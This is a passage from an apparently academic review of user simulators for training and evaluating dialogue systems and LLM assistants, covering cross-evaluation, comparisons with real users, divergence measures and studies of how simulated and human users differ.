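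All three strategies scored about the same when tested with the bigram user, so a designer who had only that simulator would have missed the problem and thought them equally good.

All three user models also failed to simulate the difficulty of being asked for all four details at once, so every learned strategy opened with that request. Real people are more likely to misunderstand it, answer in a way the speech recogniser can't handle, or hang up.

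This can reverse the ranking of two strategies. During training, a completed booking earned 20 points and each action subtracted one. With a user who always answers everything, a system that asks four questions together and then confirms the four answers together takes two actions and scores 18. A system that asks one question at a time, and confirms each answer along with the next question, takes five actions and scores 15. If 30% of real people hung up when they heard four questions, the first strategy would average 0.7 × 18 − 0.3 × 1 = 12.3, and the slower one would be better. Testing each strategy with the other two simulated users would not reveal the reversal.

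To check the learned strategies without a simulator, Schatzmann and colleagues measured how closely the system's actions in each of 643 real dialogues matched each strategy, then correlated this with how well the dialogue went. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for bigram. They call the bigram correlation not significant, but their threshold of 0.195 suits a sample of about 100, and the threshold for 643 dialogues is about 0.08. The check supports the ranking but cannot settle the question of the four-part opening, because the recorded systems asked for far fewer details at a time. They did not test the strategies with people.

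### Six simulators and a hundred people per system

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) included people in their study, *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*. They built six simulated users for restaurant search and trained one dialogue system with each. Three of the simulators followed agenda rules, and three had learned what to do next from recorded dialogues. Depending on the simulator, messages came from templates, were retrieved from sentences that real users had written, or were newly generated. One of the learned simulators used a single network for everything.

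The researchers tested every system with all six simulators and with 100 people recruited online. In the table, a problem counts as half solved if the person called it partly solved.

| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator (%) | Average success with all six (%) | Problems solved for people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 98 | 82 | 81 |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 93 | 94 | 91 |
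| Agenda, generated sentences | 98 | 88 | 90 |
| Learned, templates | 98 | 62 | 78 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 97 | 57 | 82 |
| Learned, single network | 80 | 46 | 61 |

A system's success with its own simulator hardly predicted how well it served people. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.14. The average over all six simulators has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human results, and this stays the same if each system's own simulator is left out. That is encouraging for cross-evaluation, but with only six systems, a correlation of 0.83 narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level, and the human scores have margins of error of 5 to 7 points.

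The averages ranked the systems better than they predicted the systems' success rates with people. The system trained with learned behaviour and retrieved sentences succeeded in 57% of simulated dialogues but solved 82% of people's problems. Its average was low because it failed in most dialogues with the three agenda-based users. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the learned simulators, which rarely asked whether anything else was on offer. Systems trained with them had little practice with that question, which the agenda-based users asked often. How far this lowered the average therefore depended on how many of the six test users followed agenda rules, not on how often real people ask the question.

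Judging the simulators by reading their dialogues would have been misleading. Ten volunteers gave the highest overall rating, 4.74 out of 5, to the learned simulator that used templates, but the system it trained came fifth out of six when people tested the systems. The simulator that trained the best system was rated 3.74. Its sentences were less fluent but more varied, and Shi and colleagues think the variety prepared its system for the many ways people phrase a request.

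### The same assistant, trained with four different users

Users of modern chatbots rarely have goals that fit into four slots. They may want a better opening paragraph or a gentler tone, and discover what they want as they go. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of simulator affects an assistant trained for this kind of conversation. They kept the starting assistant, the training method and the scoring constant, and changed only the simulated user.

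All four main simulators used the same language model, with 14 billion parameters:

- The plain role-player follows a written instruction to act as a human user, from the first message on.
- The second role-player starts from a real person's opening message and makes up the rest.
- The third also starts from a real opening, and receives a random persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors.
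- The fine-tuned simulator also starts from a real opening. It learned to predict users' messages, and when they would stop, from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT. It is a behaviour clone for conversation.

Each simulated conversation has a hidden intent, which is a language model's summary of what the user in a real WildChat conversation was trying to achieve. The simulator receives this summary, but the assistant receives only the messages. After at most five exchanges, two other language models read the conversation and the hidden intent and give the assistant a score from 0 to 10 for how well it met the user's need, how useful it was and how clearly it wrote. The assistant holds five conversations from each starting point, and training reinforces what it did in those that scored above the average of the five. One training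 run uses about 100,000 conversations.

In the main test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked with two of three assistants: the starting model, the one trained with the plain role-player and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. For at least five turns, they read two replies side by side, chose the better one and continued from it.

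The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the starting model (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9%), so people noticed no improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the starting model (54.3 to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the role-player (53.4 to 61.1%). In Overcooked, training with a clone of human players also produced a better partner for people than training with artificial players.

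A win rate of 58% is a moderate advantage, and it may be higher than it would otherwise be because the study used only writing tasks. Suh and colleagues also tested their assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 WildChat conversations held out from training, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements for the next reply. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the plain role-player by 12.9 percentage points on creative writing, 11.8 on role-playing and 10.2 on editing. The difference was not significant on mathematics and coding, where tasks usually have a correct answer that does not depend on the user's taste.

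### Personas, model size and unfamiliar simulators

The participants never tried the assistants trained with the two improved role-players, so the comparison between these role-players and the fine-tuned simulator relies on automatic scores. The first row of the table gives the percentage of WildBench requirements that each assistant met. The other rows give the judges' scores, out of 100, when each assistant talked to each simulator. The "later" simulator was trained on people's conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT and was not used to train any assistant.

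| Test | Starting model | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with role-player, real openings | Trained with role-player, personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench requirements met (%) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
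| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Later fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator had a 7.9-point advantage over the plain role-player. Giving the role-player real opening messages closed 3.0 points of that gap. Adding personas closed another 1.1, but the assistant trained with personas won only 51.0% (± 2.8) of direct comparisons with the one trained without them, which could be chance. People's preference in the human study may therefore be partly due to the real openings rather than the fine-tuned replies. A further human test with the second role-player would separate the two effects.

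Larger models helped the fine-tuned simulator more than they helped role-players with personas. Assistants trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8% of the requirements when it had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Those trained with role-players built on newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters met 57.5 and 59.2%. The assistant trained with the larger role-player had a win rate of 53.3% (± 2.7) against the one trained with the smaller, so Suh and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that larger models do not help role-players. Still, writing better evidently does not make a model a much more realistic user.

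The other rows show why testing an assistant with the simulator that trained it is misleading. When the plain role-player played the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap between them was almost 10 points. The assistant trained with the second role-player also fell further behind at each later turn when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but the gap stayed flat when the second role-player did.

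Later work found a difference in the same direction, but a smaller one. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used the same WildBench procedure with an assistant of 1.5 billion parameters. The assistant met 28.8% of requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a prompted simulator and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. Both kinds of simulator started from real openings. Suh and colleagues had found a gap of 5.1 points between assistants of the same size trained with the corresponding simulators. Naous and colleagues used simulators with only 4 billion parameters, which may explain their smaller gap if fine-tuning helps much only in larger simulators.

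### What a cooperative user fails to teach

Suh and colleagues attribute the role-player's failure to its overly predictable and cooperative behaviour. Chatbot companies train language models to be clear and helpful, and prompting a model to act as a user does not remove these habits. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found that simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, while real people built up a plan step by step. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) says that simulated users create an "easy mode" for the assistant.

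An assistant learns to infer unstated wishes only if users leave some of them unstated. Suppose half of all users want a short text, and the other half don't mind about length and never mention it. Suppose also that simulated users who want a short text say so in their first message 95% of the time, while real ones do so 40% of the time. When a first message does not mention length, the probability that the user wants a short text is 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or about 5%, for a simulated user and 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or about 38%, for a real one.

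If the penalty is 1 for a text of the wrong length and 0.1 for asking a question, the assistant should write immediately for the simulated user but ask the real user first, so training with the simulator would teach it not to ask. This is the same mistake as the observer's confidence about Ben's left turns, except that here the misleading evidence is something the person did not do.

Cooperative replies also make wrong guesses seem less harmful than they would be with real users. If the simulated user clearly explains what was wrong after every misunderstanding, an assistant that guessed badly does nearly as well as one that guessed well. The five conversations in a group then get similar scores, so training has little to reinforce. Real users may respond to a misunderstanding with a vague complaint, rephrase the request or leave. The role-players almost never ended a conversation when the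 real user had, while the fine-tuned simulator usually did.

Instructions did not solve this, although the role-players were prompted to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and let the assistant ask for details. An impatient persona can make a simulated user terse, but the language model still determines which details are left out, and nothing ensures that impatient people would omit the same ones.

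Fine-tuned simulators have a different weakness. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that they often struggle to pursue the precise intent they are given. In goal inference, that intent serves as the correct answer, so if a simulated user is supposed to want a formal letter but drifts into asking for a friendly one, the judges may mark down an assistant that correctly followed the user's messages. Suh and colleagues also expect the simulator to become less realistic as training changes the assistant, because the simulator then has to respond to replies unlike those in WildChat. They suggest starting simulated conversations from the middle of real ones, so that the simulator's errors have fewer turns to build up.

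### Better inference or just better answers?

People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, but the study did not measure whether it inferred their goals better. Participants described its writing as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, which is consistent with better goal inference. They also praised its organisation and headings, which an assistant can provide without knowing anything about the user. Some disliked its longer replies when they wanted brief ones, which suggests that it did not always infer their wishes.

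The hidden intents left fairly little to infer. In an example from the paper, the simulator's intent is to convert a website into a PDF, and the user's opening message asks for that. A short summary of a conversation also omits most of the hard-to-guess preferences, such as how formal the text should be. The simulator can make these up during the conversation, but the judges cannot check an assistant's early guess against a preference missing from the summary.

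An experiment without a simulator supports the same conclusion. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write single replies to real WildChat conversations, using the same judges. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 61.5% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and each won about half of their direct comparisons. Training on single replies could not reward the assistant for asking a question whose benefit would come later. So an assistant can achieve nearly the whole gain on this benchmark just by training on messages that real people wrote.

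WildBench favoured that assistant because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation. In longer conversations with the five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored between 0.9 and 2.2 points higher. Learning to handle a whole conversation may therefore have helped somewhat, but people never compared the two assistants.

A direct test would give each participant a few specific preferences, or record the ones they already have, and count how many the assistant satisfies before the participant mentions them. It could also pause the conversation and have the assistant predict those preferences and give a probability for each prediction. The human study offers a possible starting point, because before writing, participants answered questions such as who their blog post was for.

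### Cross-evaluation as a substitute for human tests

Cross-evaluation is good at detecting one kind of failure, in which a system depends on a quirk of its training simulator that the test simulators lack. It exposed the bigram strategy, the restaurant systems that had rarely been asked for anything else, the assistant trained with the plain role-player, and the Minecraft assistants trained with near-perfect builders. A designer who tests only with the training simulator would miss all of these failures. The additional tests need no new training or volunteers.

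Comparing assistants on simulated users requires at least one demanding simulator. Every trained assistant scored about 88 with the plain role-player, just as every flight-booking strategy did equally well with the bigram user. Adding more undemanding simulators to the average would have made the assistants look more alike. The lowest score, or the score with the simulator closest to real users, is often more useful than the average.

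Agreement between simulators is weak evidence of their accuracy when they share a bias. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had one fixed customer-service agent talk to real people and to simulated ones. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial language models played the user. The three simulated success rates were within two points of each other, yet all were about 20 points too high. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real and simulated users across 24 simulators, so the problem is not limited to a few models.

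Phan and colleagues also trained agents with a simulator they had built from human conversations. These agents did better than agents trained with a commercial model when tested on each of nine simulators that neither group had trained with. That is good evidence that the advantage does not depend on one simulator's quirks. How far the advantage carries over to people depends on how differently the nine simulators were built.

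A test simulator built from separate data gives better protection. The later fine-tuned simulator in Suh and colleagues' study was trained on different conversations, held with other versions of ChatGPT. In tests with it, the assistant trained with personas trailed by 6.0 points, compared with 2.2 points with the original simulator. But both simulators were trained on English conversations collected by the same project using the same method. If WildChat contributors seldom behave in some way that other users do, that behaviour will be too rare in both simulators.

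Using the same scoring in training and evaluation can also hide a simulator's failures. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the assistant trained with the plain role-player still scored 12 points higher than the starting model, yet people had no preference between that assistant and the starting model. This is likely because the cross-evaluation changed the simulated user but kept the training reward, so an assistant that had learned to write responses the judges score highly would keep that advantage with every simulator. On WildBench, which used other language models as judges, the assistant improved by only 2.5 points. Designers should therefore test assistants with different judges as well as different simulated users.

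Only two of these studies, covering nine systems between them, compared cross-evaluation with human results. In both, cross-evaluation ranked the best system first but gave inaccurate estimates of the differences between systems. That makes it suitable for discarding weak versions during development, when there may be dozens to compare. A final test with people may cost less than designers assume. Suh and colleagues paid 283 participants $10 each, or $2,830, while training a single assistant took about 600 hours of processor time on specialised chips.

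## Comparing simulated users with real ones before a system is used

Cross-evaluation compares simulators with one another, so it cannot reveal a behaviour that all of them lack. If recordings of real users exist, designers can check them for behaviours missing from the simulators.

### Sorting conversations by behaviour

Mehri, Laban and colleagues describe a way to compare whole populations in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They started with 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, each with a language model's summary of what the user wanted. A simulator received each summary and talked to an assistant, so every real conversation had a simulated counterpart with the same goal. The comparison then takes four steps:

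1. Describe. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation: what they request, how they respond to the assistant, what background they give, their style, and what each message does (such as informing or confirming).
2. Embed. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists.
3. Cluster. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
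4. Count. Each cluster contains some share of the real conversations and some share of the simulated ones.

The first step makes a large difference. When the researchers embedded the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users because the counterparts discussed the same subjects in similar words. To check the clusters, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They read only the descriptions, so the check does not show whether the language model described the conversations correctly.

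### Behaviour that a simulator misses or invents

Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in cluster c, and Q(c) the share of simulated ones. Mehri and colleagues report three measures:

- Forward KL: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]
- Backward KL: KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(c) log [Q(c) / P(c)]
- Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence: ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q

Forward KL, which Hong and colleagues applied to single actions in Lunar Lander, is large when real people often do something the simulator rarely does. Backward KL is large when the simulator often does something real people rarely do. JS increases with both kinds of error. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical populations to 0.69 for populations that share no clusters.

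A made-up example with three clusters shows how the measures differ.

| | Real users | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives terse orders | 50% | 1% | 25% |
| Refines the request step by step | 49% | 98% | 25% |
| Thanks the assistant effusively | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Forward KL | – | 1.62 | 0.64 |
| Backward KL | – | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| JS | – | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Half of the real users give terse orders, but Simulator A almost never does. Simulator B covers both common behaviours but produces many more grateful users than the real population has. JS divergence is the same for both simulators, so it measures the size of the gap but not its kind. Of the three measures, forward KL comes closest to measuring coverage.

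### Twenty-four simulators

All the simulators that Mehri and colleagues tested were language models, two of them trained specifically to imitate users. The table gives the JS divergence from real users for some of the simulators.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion (trained to imitate users) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
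| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (trained to imitate users) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

With 5,000 conversations on each side and 500 clusters, chance alone would produce a JS of about 0.025, so the method could hardly distinguish the two groups of real users. The best simulator on coding was almost nine times as far from real users as the two groups were from each other, and every simulator did worse on writing than on coding. UserLM-8b had the best writing score, but its training data overlap with the test conversations. Larger models were not reliably better, as the results for the two Llama models show.

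The KL figures need more caution. JS can never exceed a quarter of the sum of forward and backward KL. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the published KL values of 0.260 and 0.256 would limit JS to 0.129, yet the paper reports 0.246. The researchers probably smoothed the KL figures by adding a little probability to every cluster, which avoids dividing by zero but makes the two populations look more alike.

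Some of the gap may also come from the assistant, because the people in WildChat talked to ChatGPT while the simulators talked to a Qwen model. Simulated users may be effusive partly because their assistant is. The baseline of 0.028 does not account for the difference in assistants, since both groups of real users had talked to ChatGPT.

On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the way people ask for alternatives and reject proposed solutions, but it missed terse, businesslike exchanges and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Across all the simulators, simulated users matched real ones relatively well on requests and background information, and less well on style and the function of each message. These results are better for goal inference than the overall figures suggest, because requests usually reveal more about a user's goal than thanks do.

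### Mixing simulators

Designers can narrow the gap by choosing between two simulators at random for each conversation, provided they err in different ways. In the three-cluster example, an equal mixture of A and B has a JS of 0.13, compared with 0.19 for either alone.

Mehri and colleagues measured smaller improvements. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the JS to 0.226 on coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 on writing. On coding, mixing gemma-4-31B with UserLM-8b gave 0.270, compared with 0.297 for gemma alone and 0.349 for UserLM alone. Mixing gemma-4-31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, gave 0.346, worse than gemma alone.

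A mixture of simulators cannot produce a behaviour that none of its members shows, and many of these simulators are similar. The JS was below 0.10 in 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, and models from the same family were usually the most similar.

### Real people in a customer-service test

WildChat users pursued their own goals, but the researchers had to infer those goals from the conversations. In tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the goals are known because each customer has written instructions, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent looks up and changes records, and a program then checks whether the database and the agent's answers are correct. A language model normally plays the customer.

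In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play an agent's customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. The same agent also served 31 user simulators.

The researchers summarise the comparison in the User-Sim Index (USI), the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them compare behaviour: style, how much information users give and when, how they handle clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. The fifth compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that people and simulators give the agent afterwards. Each behavioural score averages several measurements of the form

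100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's value and H is the human one. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. Groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Differences in the transcripts may explain the gap. People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered the agent's questions in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three. When the agent found the wrong booking in another task, the person just repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested a way forward.

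A success rate closer to the human one does not prove that a simulator is realistic. The agent succeeded less often with the four simulators built specifically to imitate people than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following the instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched human success rates as closely as groups of people matched each other, but scored only 26 for style. The program's scoring is also a poor guide to whether customers got what they wanted, since participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures.

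The behavioural scores compare averages, so they can hide differences between users, just as the pooled Lunar Lander player can. Clustering whole conversations can reveal these differences.

Seven simulators appear both in this study and in that of Mehri and colleagues.

| Simulator | JS on coding (lower is closer to people) | USI (higher is closer to people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 61.7 |
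| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 | 62.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.343 | 67.8 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 62.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 64.6 |

If anything, the rankings are reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 24 on coding, came 27th of 31 on the USI, and HumanLM-opinion came last. Seven simulators are too few to establish a reversal, and the studies differ in both task and measure. Still, a designer should not assume that a simulator that resembles real users in coding tasks will also resemble them in refund requests.

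Telling a simulator how real users behave does not reliably make it behave more like them. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans on those tasks, but the share that were uncertain rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Overall, its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

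### Differences between groups of users

Averages over all participants can also hide a group that the simulator represents badly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of tau-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

The first test used all 115 retail tasks to measure how much the choice of simulator matters. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Sonnet 4.5 did. That gap of about 9 points could easily be larger than the difference between two agents that a designer wants to compare.

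For the human comparison, the researchers sorted the 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. Their calibration error is

Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with the simulator at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For US participants, the error was 15.1 points, although the overall success rates were fairly close, at 45.2% with people and 50.0% with the simulator. The errors at different levels partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded in three runs out of five, the human figure was 39.0%.

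Part of this pattern would appear even if the simulator were perfect, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's success rate. A task with a true success rate of 10% fails all five runs in 59% of cases, so the "0%" level probably contains tasks that are hard but not impossible. New simulated runs on the same tasks would show how much of the error this explains.

The differences between groups are stronger evidence, because every group faced the same simulated figures.

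| Participants | Success with people (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The difference in success rates between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI (p < 0.001). It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The study compared White speakers of one dialect with Black speakers of the other, so it cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not significant. With around 40 people in each national group, even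 a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of about 5 points by chance.

The agent also failed for different reasons with real and simulated users. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with each and blamed the user in 62% of the real conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. The real users misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A designer who studied only the simulated failures would put too much effort into fixing the agent's own mistakes and too little into helping it handle confused customers.

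Simple corrections to the simulator helped some groups and hurt others. Telling it to be less polite reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving it an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while giving it a Kenyan name and home city increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points. A simulator that suits a group on average may still not suit a particular member, and only a test during use can reveal this.

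### A deliberately bad assistant

Designers use simulators to test and train new assistants, so a simulator has to react realistically to assistants that the people it was modeled on never used. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for testing this, with 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes. Without telling participants, the researchers sent about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to one that misread keywords, digressed into trivia and searched badly. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at every turn. On average, they reported more frustration with the bad assistant (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38).

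Meshi and colleagues compared a simulator that followed written instructions, one that also received three similar human conversations as examples, and one fine-tuned on the human conversations. The two that used human data were closer to people on most statistics, such as message length and how often users rejected a suggestion. But a classifier trained to recognise simulated conversations was 99% accurate, and it gave simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and word pairs was 92% accurate, so much of the difference is in word choice. Classifier accuracy doesn't show whether these differences matter for the assistant.

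In the more useful test, the data-driven simulators had data only from conversations with the good assistant before they talked to the bad one. They showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The simulator that only followed instructions stayed polite and patient, according to Meshi and Goldman (2026), in Google's account of *ConvApparel*. This is good evidence that a simulator can learn something from human data about how people react, as well as how they phrase things. However, the test covered only one kind of bad assistant, and plausible reactions may be easier to simulate for a confusing assistant than for a competent but curt one.

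### When the assistant changes

An expanded version of the dataset includes many more styles of assistant. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, trained simulators on people's conversations with nine assistants and tested them with four others. One of the four was extremely terse. Real users' messages to it averaged 11.7 words, and 11.9% were negative in tone. Messages from a simulator trained in a common way averaged 25.4 words, and 26.8% were negative.

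The problem came from the labels that researchers often use to make a simulator controllable. A language model reads each complete conversation and labels the user, for instance as easily frustrated. The simulator then learns to produce the user's messages from the label and the conversation so far. But if the recorded assistant was unhelpful, the label partly reflects the assistant's behavior, and the simulator will produce equally frustrated messages with a helpful assistant.

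Tennenholtz and colleagues describe a customer who buys one item 80% of the time when an assistant recommends it, and another item 20% of the time. The recorded assistant recommended each item equally often, so half of the recorded conversations are labelled "buys". A new assistant that always recommends the first item would sell it 80% of the time. But a simulated customer whose labels are drawn from the recordings still buys only 50% of the time, so the designer sees no improvement.

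Two changes largely solved this. The simulator predicted the user's mood and intention at each turn, using only what had happened so far, and it received the new assistant's instructions. With both changes, it wrote 11.8 words per message to the terse assistant, and 12.2% of its messages were negative. Designers can make the first change without knowing anything about the new assistant.

The same problem may affect the goals in other studies, such as the comparison of 24 simulators, in which a language model derived each user's goal from a conversation with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT suggested adding a chart and the user agreed, the derived goal may include a chart that the user had not originally wanted.

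### Repairing simulators with recorded users

Recordings can also supply the missing behaviour. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn the WildChat messages of 7,275 people into profiles. Each profile consists of instructions, such as leaving out final punctuation, and most instructions come with examples from that person's messages. The simulator receives a profile along with its task.

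A language model then judged whether simulated conversations matched the originals in five respects. With the profiles, the average match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge was already at 93% and did not change. The average for the other four rose from about 7% to 33%, so most conversations still did not match in those respects. Linguistic style remained the hardest to match, at 26.2%.

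With these profiles, the tau-bench agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. In one case, a simulated user with a terse profile left out which reservations to cancel, and the agent cancelled four instead of two. The direction fits what Zhou and colleagues found with real people, but the effect ranged from a rise of 7.3 points to a fall of 15.5, depending on the simulator. Without results from real people on the same tasks, a lower success rate could also mean that the profile distracted the simulator from its instructions.

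A more basic limitation for goal inference is that a simulated user's style is unrelated to their goal. Under the simulator's prompt, the task determines what to say and the profile determines how to say it, and Zhu and colleagues assigned profiles to tasks at random. If real people write more curtly when they want a refund than when they want advice, a network trained on these users could not learn that. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a later method that learns a numerical representation of each user and can generate new ones, whereas RealUserSim reuses profiles of observed people. New profiles could fill gaps between recorded users, but they are still limited by who appears in the recordings, and WildChat's users are disproportionately young and educated.

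### Similar behaviour, different goals

Suppose half the people who ask an assistant to work on a draft want a complete rewrite and half want light editing. Among real users, 20% of those who want a rewrite and 80% of those who want light editing write only "make this better". Among simulated users, these percentages are reversed. In both populations, half of all users write "make this better", so forward KL, backward KL and JS are all zero. Yet a network trained on the simulated users would give an 80% probability that a user who writes "make this better" wants a rewrite, when the correct value is 20%.

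A standard identity shows what the comparison leaves out. Let b be behaviour and g a goal, and suppose that each goal is equally common among real and simulated users. Then

E[KL(P(b | g) ‖ Q(b | g))] = KL(P(b) ‖ Q(b)) + E[KL(P(g | b) ‖ Q(g | b))]

The left side measures how differently real and simulated people act when they want the same thing. The first term on the right is the forward KL between the two populations as a whole. The second is the average error an ideal observer of simulated people would make when inferring real people's goals. In the draft example, the left side is 0.83, and all of it comes from the second term.

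Simulated and real users can also differ in ways that don't affect intent inference. If simulated users thank the assistant too often regardless of their goal, the thanks carry no information about that goal, so an ideal observer loses nothing. A large gap between the populations is therefore a reason to investigate, but a small one is not enough to trust the system's inferences. *ConvApparel* likewise treats the realism needed to train a good assistant as an open question, although Suh and colleagues did get a better assistant from a simulator trained on human messages.

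Measuring the left side requires real people's goals, and outside observers may not be a reliable source for them. When Meshi and colleagues asked a language model to judge shoppers' satisfaction from the conversations, its ratings correlated at only 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports. Human readers did no better, at 0.16. The model and the human readers agreed with each other much more, at 0.58, so agreement between judges would have been a misleading sign of accuracy. Satisfaction is probably harder to infer than a shopping goal, but unstated preferences may be just as hard to infer. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions, including intent and emotion, but it also starts from a summary of what the user was trying to do.

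The human tau-bench recordings avoid this problem because the participants received their goals in writing. Zhou and colleagues collected three conversations per task, too few to compare behaviour goal by goal. Seshadri and colleagues collected nearly 80 for each of their 18 tasks, enough for a comparison with a handful of clusters. Researchers could also cut each conversation off partway and test whether a network trained on simulated customers can infer what the person wants. This test might still be too easy, because people who have just read their goal on a screen may state it more completely than people who have to choose their own words.

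## Recognising during use a person the simulations did not cover

Comparisons made before release cover whole populations, but a system in use has to infer from a few of one person's actions whether its training prepared it for that person.

### Confidence outside the training population

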